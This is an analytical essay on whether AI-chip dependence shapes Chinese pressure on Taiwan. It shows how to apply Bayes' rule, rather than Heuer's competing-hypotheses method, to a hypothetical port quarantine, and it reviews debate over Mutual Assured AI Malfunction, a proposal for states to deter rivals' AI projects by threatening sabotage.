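A threat to cut off supplies works only on a state that is still receiving them. China cannot lose access to EUV machines because the Dutch government has never let ASML sell it any. It could still lose a good deal, including the older lithography tools that its factories buy from ASML. Pham and Scholten discuss the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. If he is right, every new American chip control weakens the shield a little, because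 it gives Beijing less reason to expect trade to continue.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that China could gain ground on the United States in AI if Taiwan's chip factories stopped. The American lead is narrow and rests largely on chips from Taiwan, which China can no longer buy freely, so American AI companies would lose far more than Chinese ones. China would benefit even if it lacked the spare parts and engineers to run the factories itself. Chinese companies are short of computing power. The head of Huawei's cloud business said in 2024 that nobody would deny China had "limited computing power", and the AI company DeepSeek put off releasing a model because it lacked compute.

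If the proposed foundry rule led Chinese firms to stop relying on TSMC, Beijing would have less to lose if TSMC's factories shut down. But wanting to give Chinese chipmakers more customers would explain the rule just as well, so it is hardly evidence of a plan to deny chips to America.

Denial is much more plausible as an additional motive than as the only one. China has safer ways to hurt American AI than risking a war with the United States, and it has been reluctant to use even those. When Washington tightened its chip controls in November 2026, Beijing extended its suspension of the gallium ban. Beijing may only have been waiting for a better moment, but a government that careful is unlikely to start a war over chips.

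Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to remain the main influence on Beijing's decisions, but they worry that China could achieve unification and slow American AI with one attack. If Chinese leaders thought unification alone was almost worth a war, the prospect of also slowing American AI might persuade them to start one.

### Could fear of American AI set the date?

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. In this case, Beijing would fear that the United States was about to use AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. That fear could explain why China moved against Taiwan in a particular year, even if it had wanted the island for eighty years.

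In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney explains why promises might not help. Countries usually keep agreements partly because others can punish them for cheating. Nobody could punish a country that held a decisive advantage, so an American promise to use its AI kindly would be worthless when it mattered. Delaney concludes that there could be a rational case for attacking first. He thinks a country developing superintelligence alone would have a more than 50% chance of gaining such an advantage. One reader who had looked into the question replied that the chance was below 10%, mainly because a rival's nuclear weapons are hard to neutralise.

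Beijing would also have to be fairly sure of several things at once. Patell and Guest list three: that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that Washington would want to use it against China. If Chinese leaders gave each a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, they would see a one in eight chance of the worst happening, which is frightening but much less so than certainty. They might also expect to catch up after a few years.

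The most systematic study of the problem is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Burdette and Demelash for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It examines what might happen if states came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same result. Patell and Guest place their estimate at the low end of the published range. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage, is near the high end.

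The RAND study names four factors that affect the danger: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. Clark (2025) quotes them in full in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. Applied to Taiwan, the four factors give a mixed picture.

Leaders fear the shift in power most if they expect it to be large, fast and permanent. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the country that is behind will have time to catch up. China's position is now closer to this less frightening case. By most estimates, American models lead Chinese ones by months, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes how Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, unsettled Washington and Wall Street in July 2026.

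An attack on Taiwan would slow American AI only gradually, because it would stop new chips from reaching American companies but would not affect the ones already in their data centres. If Chinese leaders waited until an American breakthrough was obvious, the chips behind it would already be installed. To have much effect, they would have to attack years earlier, when the danger was still speculative and hard to use as an argument for war.

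Pressure on Taiwan would be less dangerous for Beijing than bombing data centres in the United States, which has nuclear weapons, but it would still risk war with the United States. The expectation of conflict is the factor that most supports the timing argument, because Xi has accused Washington of trying to contain China, and a leader who thinks a fight is coming has less to lose by having it early.

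Burdette and Demelash also find that states are more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This counts against the theory that China would strike Taiwan out of fear. The finding implies that if the United States reached AGI first, an American preventive attack on Chinese AI projects would be more likely than a Chinese attack to stop American AI.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that AI would lead to preventive war. Governments without direct experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless computing. But Rendall et al. think AI could make a crisis more dangerous once it had started. Suppose Beijing quarantines Taiwan's ports over an arms sale, expecting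 to end the quarantine within a month. Washington, afraid of losing the chips it needs for AI, breaks the quarantine by force, and Beijing feels it cannot back down. AI would then be an important cause of the war, even though it played no part in Beijing's decision to impose the quarantine.

### What Beijing thinks about advanced AI

The timing argument works only if Chinese leaders take the prospect of decisive AI seriously, and the evidence on that is thin. Chinese military writers watch American AI companies closely, though. Patell and Guest cite research on how these writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. The writers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. Officers who reason that way might see a private San Francisco company's new model as something close to a weapons test.

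But the government has mostly responded by trying to do without foreign technology. At an April 2025 meeting of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, Xi told officials to face up to China's gaps in AI and master high-end chips and basic software. Rendall and his co-authors think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that Beijing appears more interested in using AI in areas like robotics, and may think American talk of AGI is hype. They wrote in August 2025 that faster progress in American laboratories could force Chinese leaders to reconsider. Progress since then has been very fast, and Beijing's visible response has been to open talks on AI risks and leave the mineral truce in place.

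Nobody outside China's leadership knows what Xi's advisers have told him, and American analysts are especially likely to assume that he thinks as they do on this subject.

### Too many clocks

Even good evidence about when China plans to act may not show why it chose that date. Xi has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, though the order doesn't commit them to invading. The Communist Party congress late that year may begin Xi's last term or end his rule. Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think American companies will depend heavily on Taiwan until about 2030, because even chips made at TSMC's plant in Arizona have to be sent to Taiwan for packaging. After that, cutting off the island would hurt American AI less, so a government that wanted to hurt American AI would have a reason to act before then.

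A blockade in early 2028 would therefore be consistent with fear of American AI, a Taiwanese election, a distracted Washington and an ageing leader's ambitions. McCallion argues that American efforts to arm Taiwan may persuade Beijing that its chances of winning are getting worse, which would give it another reason to act soon, unrelated to AI. Some of the dates could also support opposite predictions. For example, the congress might push Xi to act before he leaves, or make him want a quiet year.

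The timing argument would be much stronger if China acted in a politically quiet year, soon after an American AI advance that Chinese officials had discussed with alarm.

The distinction between cause and timing also affects what might prevent a war. If unification is the cause and AI only determines the timing, then reassuring Beijing about American AI could delay a war by several years without removing the danger. Reassurance about Taiwan's status would address the cause but might do little to deter a leader who thought time was running out.

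### Why Taiwan may matter more to Washington

A September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article argues that the AI race has changed Washington's stake in Taiwan more than Beijing's. Nvidia's newest computing platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan. AMD's rival system depends on several Taiwanese companies, and OpenAI went to TSMC to make Jalapeño, the first chip it has helped design. Trump says he expects the United States to have half the chipmaking business by 2029, but the article says the new American factories are unlikely to make much difference before the competition with China reaches a decisive stage.

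The dependence on Taiwan's chips is beyond dispute, but whether it has changed Washington's policy is less clear. Trump said after the May summit that he had not decided whether to go ahead with a major arms package for Taiwan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying US-China ties* (2026). In September, the White House's summary of Xi's visit left out Taiwan, while China's mentioned it, according to Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026). If AI had made Taiwan more important to the president, one might expect firmer language and quicker arms sales, though the White House may have left Taiwan out because the two sides disagreed about it. Washington has focused on moving the factories to Arizona, which suggests that it values the chips more than Taiwan itself.

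American dependence on Taiwan could still shape what China does, even if Beijing has no interest in AI itself. The more American companies need Taiwan, the more pressure China can put on Washington by threatening the island. Similarly, Norland's quarrel is not about AI, but AI determines where its pressure over resin hurts.

### What a quarantine would show

Much of the recent discussion in Washington concerns a quarantine of Taiwan rather than an invasion. In a 2024 study, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described how a quarantine might work. China could require ships bound for Taiwan to file customs papers with Beijing in advance, and send its coast guard to board those that refuse. It could begin with Kaohsiung, the port that handles more than half of Taiwan's seaborne imports. Beijing would present the quarantine as law enforcement on its own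 territory. Shipping companies that filed the papers would be accepting that claim, so the quarantine would support China's claim to sovereignty even if no cargo were lost.

A naval blockade would do little to stop chips directly, because they are light and valuable and most leave Taiwan by air. A government that mainly wanted to keep processors from American companies would concentrate on the cargo terminals at Taoyuan airport, near Taipei, while one that wanted to force Taiwan to submit would concentrate on food and fuel. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy and can store only about eleven days' supply of liquefied natural gas, which fuels a large part of its electricity.

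A fuel shortage would also affect the chip factories, which use enormous amounts of power. Whether they stopped would depend partly on whether Taiwan's government chose to keep factories running or homes lit. A halt in chip production during a quarantine would therefore be weak evidence of what China wanted. The cargoes that China's coast guard and air force chose to stop would be better evidence, but weighing it takes some arithmetic.

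Each of the rival explanations would gain or lose from different events:

| Explanation | It would gain if | It would lose if |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing wants unification | Pressure followed political events and ended with a political concession | Beijing called off the pressure in return for access to chips |
| Beijing wants to run the factories | China trained crews to operate them, or collected spare parts for EUV machines it does not own | The ban on foreign foundries took effect, or Chinese missiles hit the factories |
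| Beijing wants the factories stopped | China blocked air freight of AI chips and let food and fuel through | Chips kept leaving although China could easily have stopped them |
| Fear of American AI sets the date | China moved at a politically quiet time, soon after an American breakthrough | Several breakthroughs passed with no change in military activity |
| AI matters mainly to Washington | American support for Taiwan weakened as the Arizona plants took over production | Beijing itself began to demand chips or limits on AI in talks about Taiwan |

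Some of these signs are ambiguous. Spare parts for EUV machines would also be useful to engineers trying to copy the machines. If the factories were ruined, China might not be responsible, since some Americans have proposed destroying them to keep them out of Chinese hands. The two governments would blame each other.

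## How can an analyst weigh the evidence step by step?

Analysts watching a quarantine of Taiwan would get their evidence piece by piece, and most of it would fit more than one explanation. They could use Bayes' rule to work out how far each piece should change their minds. Intelligence agencies more often train analysts in Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which replaces probabilities with simple ratings. ACH has mostly failed to improve judgments in controlled tests.

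### Bayes' rule

The rule needs two numbers for each explanation. The prior is the probability that the explanation is true before the new evidence arrives. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true. The analyst multiplies the two for every explanation, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1. For an explanation H and a piece of evidence E, this is:

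P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is the likelihood, and P(E), the sum of the products, is the overall probability of the evidence. The result, P(H | E), becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence.

People often mistake the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, for the probability that the hypothesis is true. China would almost certainly stop leading-edge chips from leaving Taiwan if it wanted to deny compute to American companies, but a stoppage alone doesn't make that aim probable.

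A quick way to compare two explanations is to multiply the odds between them by the likelihood ratio. If unification is initially seven times as probable as compute denial, and an event then occurs that is ten times as probable under compute denial as under unification, the odds of unification to compute denial become seven to ten. Analysts call evidence diagnostic when its likelihood ratio is far from one.

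### Heuer's alternative

Heuer designed ACH to stop analysts from settling on one explanation early and collecting support for it. In the first three of its eight steps, the analyst lists all the plausible explanations, lists the evidence (including things that should have happened but didn't), and draws a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. In each cell, the analyst rates how consistent the evidence is with the explanation, usually from −2 to +2. In the fourth step, the analyst deletes evidence that fits every explanation equally well.

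The fifth step is unusual because the analyst adds up only the negative ratings, so the explanation with the least evidence against it ranks highest. The analyst then checks how much the result depends on a few critical items, reports how likely each explanation is, and names future events that would show the conclusion to be wrong.

In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer called ACH "a surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommended it for controversial questions because it leaves a record of what the analyst considered. ACH would have forced the agencies working on Iraq to write down the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons. Niemoczynski (2025) writes in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, an article in the CIA's journal, that Heuer's work is still widely influential.

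The scoring rule is harder to defend. Suppose one explanation fits four pieces of evidence very well and a fifth very badly, while another fits nothing in particular and clashes mildly with one piece. ACH ranks the second explanation higher because it scores only the clashes. The rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. But a customs exemption can only make a claim about what Beijing wants less probable. It can't refute the claim the way one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white.

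### How ACH has done in tests

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, asked 50 British intelligence analysts to judge how likely a man captured by a government was to belong to each of four tribes in his region. The correct answer could be calculated. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population, and the analysts read twelve facts about the man, such as his languages and whether he had a job, along with how common each was in each tribe. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, had just learned analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and had to use it. The others could work however they liked.

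If the twelve facts are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that the man belongs to the third tribe and a 31% chance that he belongs to the fourth, the largest tribe. The ACH group's probabilities were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points and the other group's by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Random guesses would have been wrong by 33 points. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. ACH did help analysts judge which of the twelve facts were useful, but this didn't make their answers more accurate.

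The analysts' written work helps explain the result. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, found that only 12% of the ACH group used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 52% of the others. ACH has no step for such information. Just five of the 25 analysts in the ACH group followed the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence. The experiment was therefore a better test of ACH as people use it after half a day's training than of the method Heuer designed.

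Puzzles with exact percentages are also unlike intelligence work. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), 227 Canadian graduates used vaguely worded background checks and informants of varying reliability to judge whether gang members or street artists had painted graffiti. ACH did not make their probabilities more consistent with one another.

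ACH has also failed to reduce the bias that comes from working for one side, which is probably closest to the problem AI researchers and Taiwan specialists have. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026), 159 people trained in judging witness statements assessed a child abuse case in the role of experts hired by the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court. Those in the defence role put more emphasis on evidence against the statement than those working for the alleged victim's side, and using ACH made no significant difference to this.

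Teaching people Bayes' rule doesn't reliably help either. In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) tested a technique that broke Bayes' rule into parts, and it improved accuracy no more than ACH did. But in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) briefly taught 43 analysts how to lay out the information in Bayesian problems, and their probabilities came closer to what Bayes' rule requires.

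People have done better still using software that does the calculation. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 teams with 58 individuals on three problems. The teams used a program that lets people draw diagrams of how causes and evidence are connected, then calculates the probabilities. They far outperformed the individuals, who used ordinary office software, on all three problems. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the software and how much from working in teams. The problems also supplied the input probabilities, which real analysts have to estimate.

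The easiest improvement was to adjust the analysts' answers afterwards. Mandel and his co-authors changed each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100%, which reduced the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61%, though averaging more than three analysts' answers added little. Averaging random answers reduced their error by a similar amount, so most of the gain from averaging came from individual errors cancelling out.

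### An inspection regime on Taiwan's ports

In a hypothetical case, Beijing announces that Chinese customs officers will inspect all cargo entering or leaving Taiwan by sea or air. An analyst considers three aims: unification, bargaining over trade, and denying AI compute to the United States. To keep them from overlapping, the analyst asks which mattered most to the leaders who made the decision.

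The analyst's priors are 0.75 for unification, 0.15 for trade bargaining and 0.10 for compute denial. The first is high because Beijing's claim is old and its large exercises have followed political events. The last is low partly because a valuable resource nearby is seldom the main reason for a conflict, as Meierding found with oil. All the likelihoods are invented as well:

| | Unification | Trade bargaining | Denying AI compute |
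|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood that leading-edge shipments stop | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| *Probability afterwards* | *0.78* | *0.10* | *0.11* |
| Likelihood that ordinary chips are exempt | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| *Probability afterwards* | *0.34* | *0.18* | *0.48* |
| Likelihood that the demands concern Taiwan's status | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| *Probability afterwards* | *0.63* | *0.07* | *0.30* |

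First, shipments of leading-edge chips stop. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675 for unification, 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.090 for bargaining and 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 for compute denial. These add up to 0.860, so the probability of compute denial is now 0.095 / 0.860 = 0.11. Even if Nvidia's customers panicked and newspapers focused on AI, the probability that AI is the aim would have risen by only one percentage point, because a state seeking unification would be almost as likely to stop the chips.

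A week later the inspectors begin letting through ordinary chips, such as those used in cars and washing machines. A government trying to make Taiwan submit would rarely give up that pressure, but one trying to deny compute might well do so to avoid angering carmakers worldwide. The exemption is ten times as probable under compute denial as under unification, and it raises the probability of compute denial from 0.11 to 0.48.

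Beijing then says it will end the inspections when Taipei opens talks that start from the position that the island is part of China. A state seeking unification would very probably ask for something like this. A state seeking to deny compute could make the same demand as cover, but it would risk Taipei agreeing. The probability that unification is the aim rises back to 0.63, and the probability that compute denial is the aim ends at 0.30, three times its starting value.

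The order in which the evidence arrives does not change the final figures, but the analyst has to judge each likelihood given what has already happened. For example, the 0.05 for the exemption is the probability that a state seeking unification would exempt ordinary chips after stopping the advanced ones.

ACH would probably give a different answer. The stoppage fits every aim, so the analyst would delete it from the matrix. The exemption might score −2 for unification, −1 for bargaining and 0 for compute denial, and the demand might score 0, −1 and −1 in the same order. Unification and bargaining would each total −2 and compute denial −1, so compute denial would come first. If all three aims start out equally probable, Bayes' rule also puts compute denial first, at 0.69. But the matrix has no row for the reasons to think unification more probable from the start. An analyst could keep the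 matrix, add a row for priors, and fill the other cells with likelihoods.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a Chinese ambassador repeats Beijing's demand in an interview the day after Beijing states it. Once Beijing had made the demand, an ambassador following instructions would have repeated it whatever the real aim was, so all three likelihoods are close to 1 and the probabilities should stay where they were. An analyst who treats the interview as new evidence and reuses the likelihoods from the original demand will mistakenly raise unification from 0.63 to 0.85 and lower compute denial from 0.30 to 0.13.

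In real cases, shared sources are harder to spot. Five newspapers may have relied on one official, or two intelligence agencies on the same informant. People handle such correlated evidence badly, and ACH may make them worse at it. Karvetski and Mandel report that in the experiment with Irwin, ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated facts as if they were independent. This tendency grew stronger when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

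A second piece of evidence deserves some weight of its own if it could easily have turned out differently, given the first. A secret recording of an official in Beijing's trade ministry discussing the terms for ending the inspections meets that test, but the ambassador's interview does not.

New information can also weaken evidence already counted. Korb and colleagues give the example of a wet lawn, which makes it more likely that someone ran the sprinkler. If you then learn that it rained, the rain explains the wet grass, and the probability that the sprinkler ran should fall back. In the port case, the analyst might learn that China's own electronics factories would soon have to stop without ordinary chips from Taiwan. China would then have had a reason to exempt those chips whatever its aim, just as it largely spared South Korean memory chips in the dispute over THAAD.

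If the analyst raises the likelihood of the exemption to 0.25 under unification, 0.35 under bargaining and 0.60 under compute denial, and leaves the other evidence unchanged, the probability of unification ends at 0.87 and that of compute denial at 0.10, the same as its prior. The case for compute denial therefore depended entirely on the exemption being hard to explain in any other way.

### Starting from a different prior

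A second analyst accepts every likelihood in the table but starts with compute denial at 0.15 and unification at 0.70. These priors differ from the first analyst's by five points, and few people could explain why they chose one set over the other. Yet the second analyst ends with compute denial at 0.40 and unification at 0.53, ten points away from the first analyst's 0.30 and 0.63.

Either analyst would mislead readers by reporting a single figure without showing how it changes with the prior. If they also disagree about policy, they should first find out whether they disagree about the priors or the likelihoods, because different information would settle each dispute. A count of how often past Chinese pressure had an economic aim would help with the priors, and someone who knows how Chinese customs officers classify chips could help with the likelihoods.

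Averaging different analysts' probabilities could also help. Suppose an AI researcher gives compute denial 0.60, unification 0.50 and bargaining 0.20, and a Taiwan specialist gives them 0.15, 0.90 and 0.25. Each set adds up to 1.30, so the adjustment that Mandel and his co-authors used subtracts an equal amount, here 0.10, from each number to bring the total to 1. The researcher's figures become 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the specialist's become 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15. The averages are about 0.28 for compute denial, 0.60 for unification and 0.13 for bargaining. Averaging two researchers from the same laboratory would help much less, because their errors would probably be in the same direction.

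The analyst's list of aims may also be incomplete. Before the exemption, the first analyst's figures implied only a 12% chance that it would happen. It may just have been an unlikely event, or the true explanation may not be on the list. Perhaps officials in one port wrote the exemption for a local employer, or Beijing wanted to slow American AI and gain the island with one measure. If Beijing had both aims, picking one main aim describes the decision poorly, and the chance that AI made some difference to it is higher than 0.30.

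### Choosing indicators before the crisis

An indicator is something an analyst can look for that would be more probable under one aim than another. The most useful ones come from how earlier measures on chips, minerals and data centres worked and ended:

| Indicator | Favours an AI aim | Favours another aim | How easily a state can fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item selection | The measure stops AI processors, high-bandwidth memory or packaging materials | It stops food and fuel (unification) or goods from politically powerful industries (bargaining) | Adding decoys is fairly easy, but leaving out the items that matter defeats the purpose |
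| Exemptions | Ordinary chips and their buyers are exempt | Exemptions go to friendly countries or to firms that lobby for a deal (bargaining) | Hard, because each exemption gives up some pressure |
| Timing against AI events | The measure follows a new model or chip control in a politically quiet period | It follows an election, an arms sale (unification) or a tariff (bargaining) | Easy, because a state can wait for a convenient pretext |
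| Demands | The state asks for chips or limits on AI, or never makes a demand | It asks for political talks (unification) or lower tariffs (bargaining) | Easy if the rival could never accept the demand, harder if it could |
| Prior stockpiling | The state has built up the particular chips and memory its AI firms import | It has built up food, fuel and medical supplies (unification) | Expensive to fake, but many stockpiles would suit any conflict |
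| Unused alternatives | The state passes up stronger ways to press the island | It passes up cheaper ways to hurt a rival's AI (unification or bargaining) | Hard, because it means giving up a real advantage |
| Ending conditions | Pressure ends after a concession on AI, or continues after the rival meets other demands | It ends with a political concession (unification) or a tariff cut (bargaining) | Hard, but the evidence comes late and a state may settle for less than it wanted |

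Some of these indicators overlap. Item selection and exemptions often come from the same customs list, so an analyst should not count them as two independent pieces of evidence.

Analysts should list the indicators before a crisis begins and write down how likely each one would be under each possible aim. The analysts who judged Able Archer had no such list. Setting the likelihoods in advance prevents analysts from choosing them afterwards to suit their opinions.

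Writing down the likelihoods also forces analysts to decide what the absence of an indicator would mean. In the port case, the exemption for ordinary chips had a likelihood of 0.05 under unification, 0.20 under bargaining and 0.50 under compute denial, so the likelihoods of no exemption were 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50. If the inspectors had stopped ordinary chips as well, the probability of compute denial would have fallen from 0.11 to 0.06. An analyst who would have raised that probability with or without the exemption is making the mistake that American agencies made about Iraq.

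A fixed list also protects against searching too widely. Suppose an analyst checks twenty unrelated signs, each with a 5% chance of appearing even if the crisis has nothing to do with AI. The chance that at least one appears is 64%. A minister could conclude very little from a sign found this way unless the report also covered the other nineteen.

No list will include everything that matters. The analyst can still use an unexpected event, but should estimate how likely it would have seemed a month earlier under each aim, ideally by asking a colleague who has not followed the news.

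### Allowing for deception

The likelihoods must already include the chance that a state is disguising its aim. In the port case, the analyst gave a 0.30 chance that Beijing would make a demand about Taiwan's status if its aim were compute denial. That figure could come from guessing that Beijing would disguise this aim 25% of the time, and that it would make the demand 90% of the time when disguising the aim and 10% of the time otherwise (0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30).

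If Beijing would disguise its aim three-quarters of the time, the likelihood rises to 0.70. The probability of compute denial is then 0.49, and that of unification is 0.45. The result depends heavily on the guess about disguise, which depends on what Beijing demanded. If it had demanded something Taipei could never accept, such as immediate surrender, the demand would have been a safe disguise, and the higher figure would be more reasonable.

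Suspecting deception is a reason to give evidence less weight, but seldom a reason to count it for the other side. If states seeking compute denial and states seeking unification would demand political talks equally often, the likelihood ratio is one, and the analyst should ignore the demand. It would be evidence of compute denial only if states with that aim were more likely to make it than states that wanted unification, which is hard to believe.

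Analysts also have to consider whether their information is false. Before the Iraq war, American agencies relied on an informant code-named Curveball, whose claims about biological weapons were fabricated. A common intelligence code rates a source's reliability with a letter and the information's credibility with a number, so analysts can mark a story as doubtful even when it comes from a reliable source.

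An analyst can calculate how much the possibility of forgery weakens a piece of evidence. Suppose that a leaked memo says the port inspections are meant to slow American AI. If AI were the aim, a memo like this might leak 20% of the time. If it weren't, one might still leak 1% of the time because some official had misunderstood the policy, so the likelihood ratio is 20. Now suppose that someone would forge the same memo 5% of the time whatever the aim. The two chances become about 25% and 6%, and the ratio drops to about 4. Even a small chance of forgery weakens the evidence this much because a genuine memo is so improbable under the other aims. The effect is largest for documents that seem to settle the question.

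A state that knows which indicators analysts use can work around them, so analysts should avoid publishing their exact list and should rely most on indicators that are hard to fake.

### Stating the result

American intelligence analysts have standard words for probabilities. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies, sets out seven bands. The port case has a result in all but one of them:

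| Standard wording | Probability | Result from the port case |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Bargaining, if the analyst counts the demand twice (2%) |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Bargaining (7%) |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Compute denial (30%) |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Unification, for the analyst with the second set of priors (53%) |
| Likely | 55–80% | Unification (63%) |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Unification, if the analyst counts the demand twice (85%) |
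| Almost certain | 95–99% | None |

Probability words are less precise than numbers. Compute denial is "unlikely" at both 30% and 40%, and a minister who reads that word may stop considering a possibility that has almost a one in three chance. Whether 30% is enough to act on depends on how much harm would come from being wrong in each direction, which the word doesn't convey either. Giving the number beside the word would help.

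Confidence is separate from probability and depends on how good the sources and reasoning are. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but low confidence in an estimate that a blockade has a 50% chance of happening. ODNI does not allow analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them. Its standards don't define high, moderate or low confidence, and according to the National Intelligence University, a US government institution, agencies have used the terms inconsistently as a result.

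ODNI also requires analysts to state the assumptions their argument depends on, assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change the judgment. A report on the port case might read: "It is likely (about 63%) that Beijing's main aim is unification, and unlikely (about 30%) that it is to deny AI compute to the United States. We have low confidence in these estimates because they depend heavily on one customs exemption whose purpose we do not know. If Beijing keeps stopping AI chips after Taipei agrees to talks, we would sharply raise the probability that compute denial is the main aim."

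## What do these limits mean for AI deterrence proposals?

Even a good analyst may only be able to report, with low confidence, a 30% chance that Beijing is trying to deny compute, and a minister must still decide what to do. The best-known proposal for deterring dangerous AI projects would force more such decisions. It relies on governments threatening to sabotage each other's AI work, and such a threat can change a government's AI policy only if that government can tell what the sabotage is for.

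### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without suffering a devastating reply. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate its rivals through AI can expect them to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The proposal is partly a prediction that any superpower would act against a rival that was building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every cognitive task, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it.

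The proposals arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder. A state begins by spying on the rival's projects. It can then interfere secretly, for example by spoiling a training run or tampering with a chip factory. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres, then missile strikes on them, and finally hostilities that go beyond AI. A state that starts near the bottom gives its rival a chance to back down.

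The proposal includes several measures meant to keep deterrence stable. Rivals would make clear in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody misreads a "maiming attack", the proposal's term for sabotage of an AI project. They would build data centres far from cities, learn to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service, and open their projects to inspection. They would also avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that sabotage became impossible, since the deterrent depends on everyone staying vulnerable.

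Under MAD, a state retaliates after an attack, but under MAIM it acts before its rival has attacked anyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

### Can rivals see what they are supposed to punish?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, criticised the proposal soon after it appeared, and Mazarr later restated the case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and the result could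 be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. Radar operators can see a missile coming and work out who fired it, but AI research advances in small steps, and a government can always take one more that seems too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that China would carry out a threat of sabotage, because a 2018 American policy document said that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response.

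The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose co-founder has called for an international moratorium on frontier AI, argues that the plan is circular. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), it points out that a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, but can't tell which projects are dangerous without inspections. MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. The Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises that simulate an AI race, the American and Chinese players have commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly.

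Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways monitoring could fail. American spies could see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. They could also watch the chips and miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington with a strong model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. Arnold thinks fear of such surprises could make each side want to strike first.

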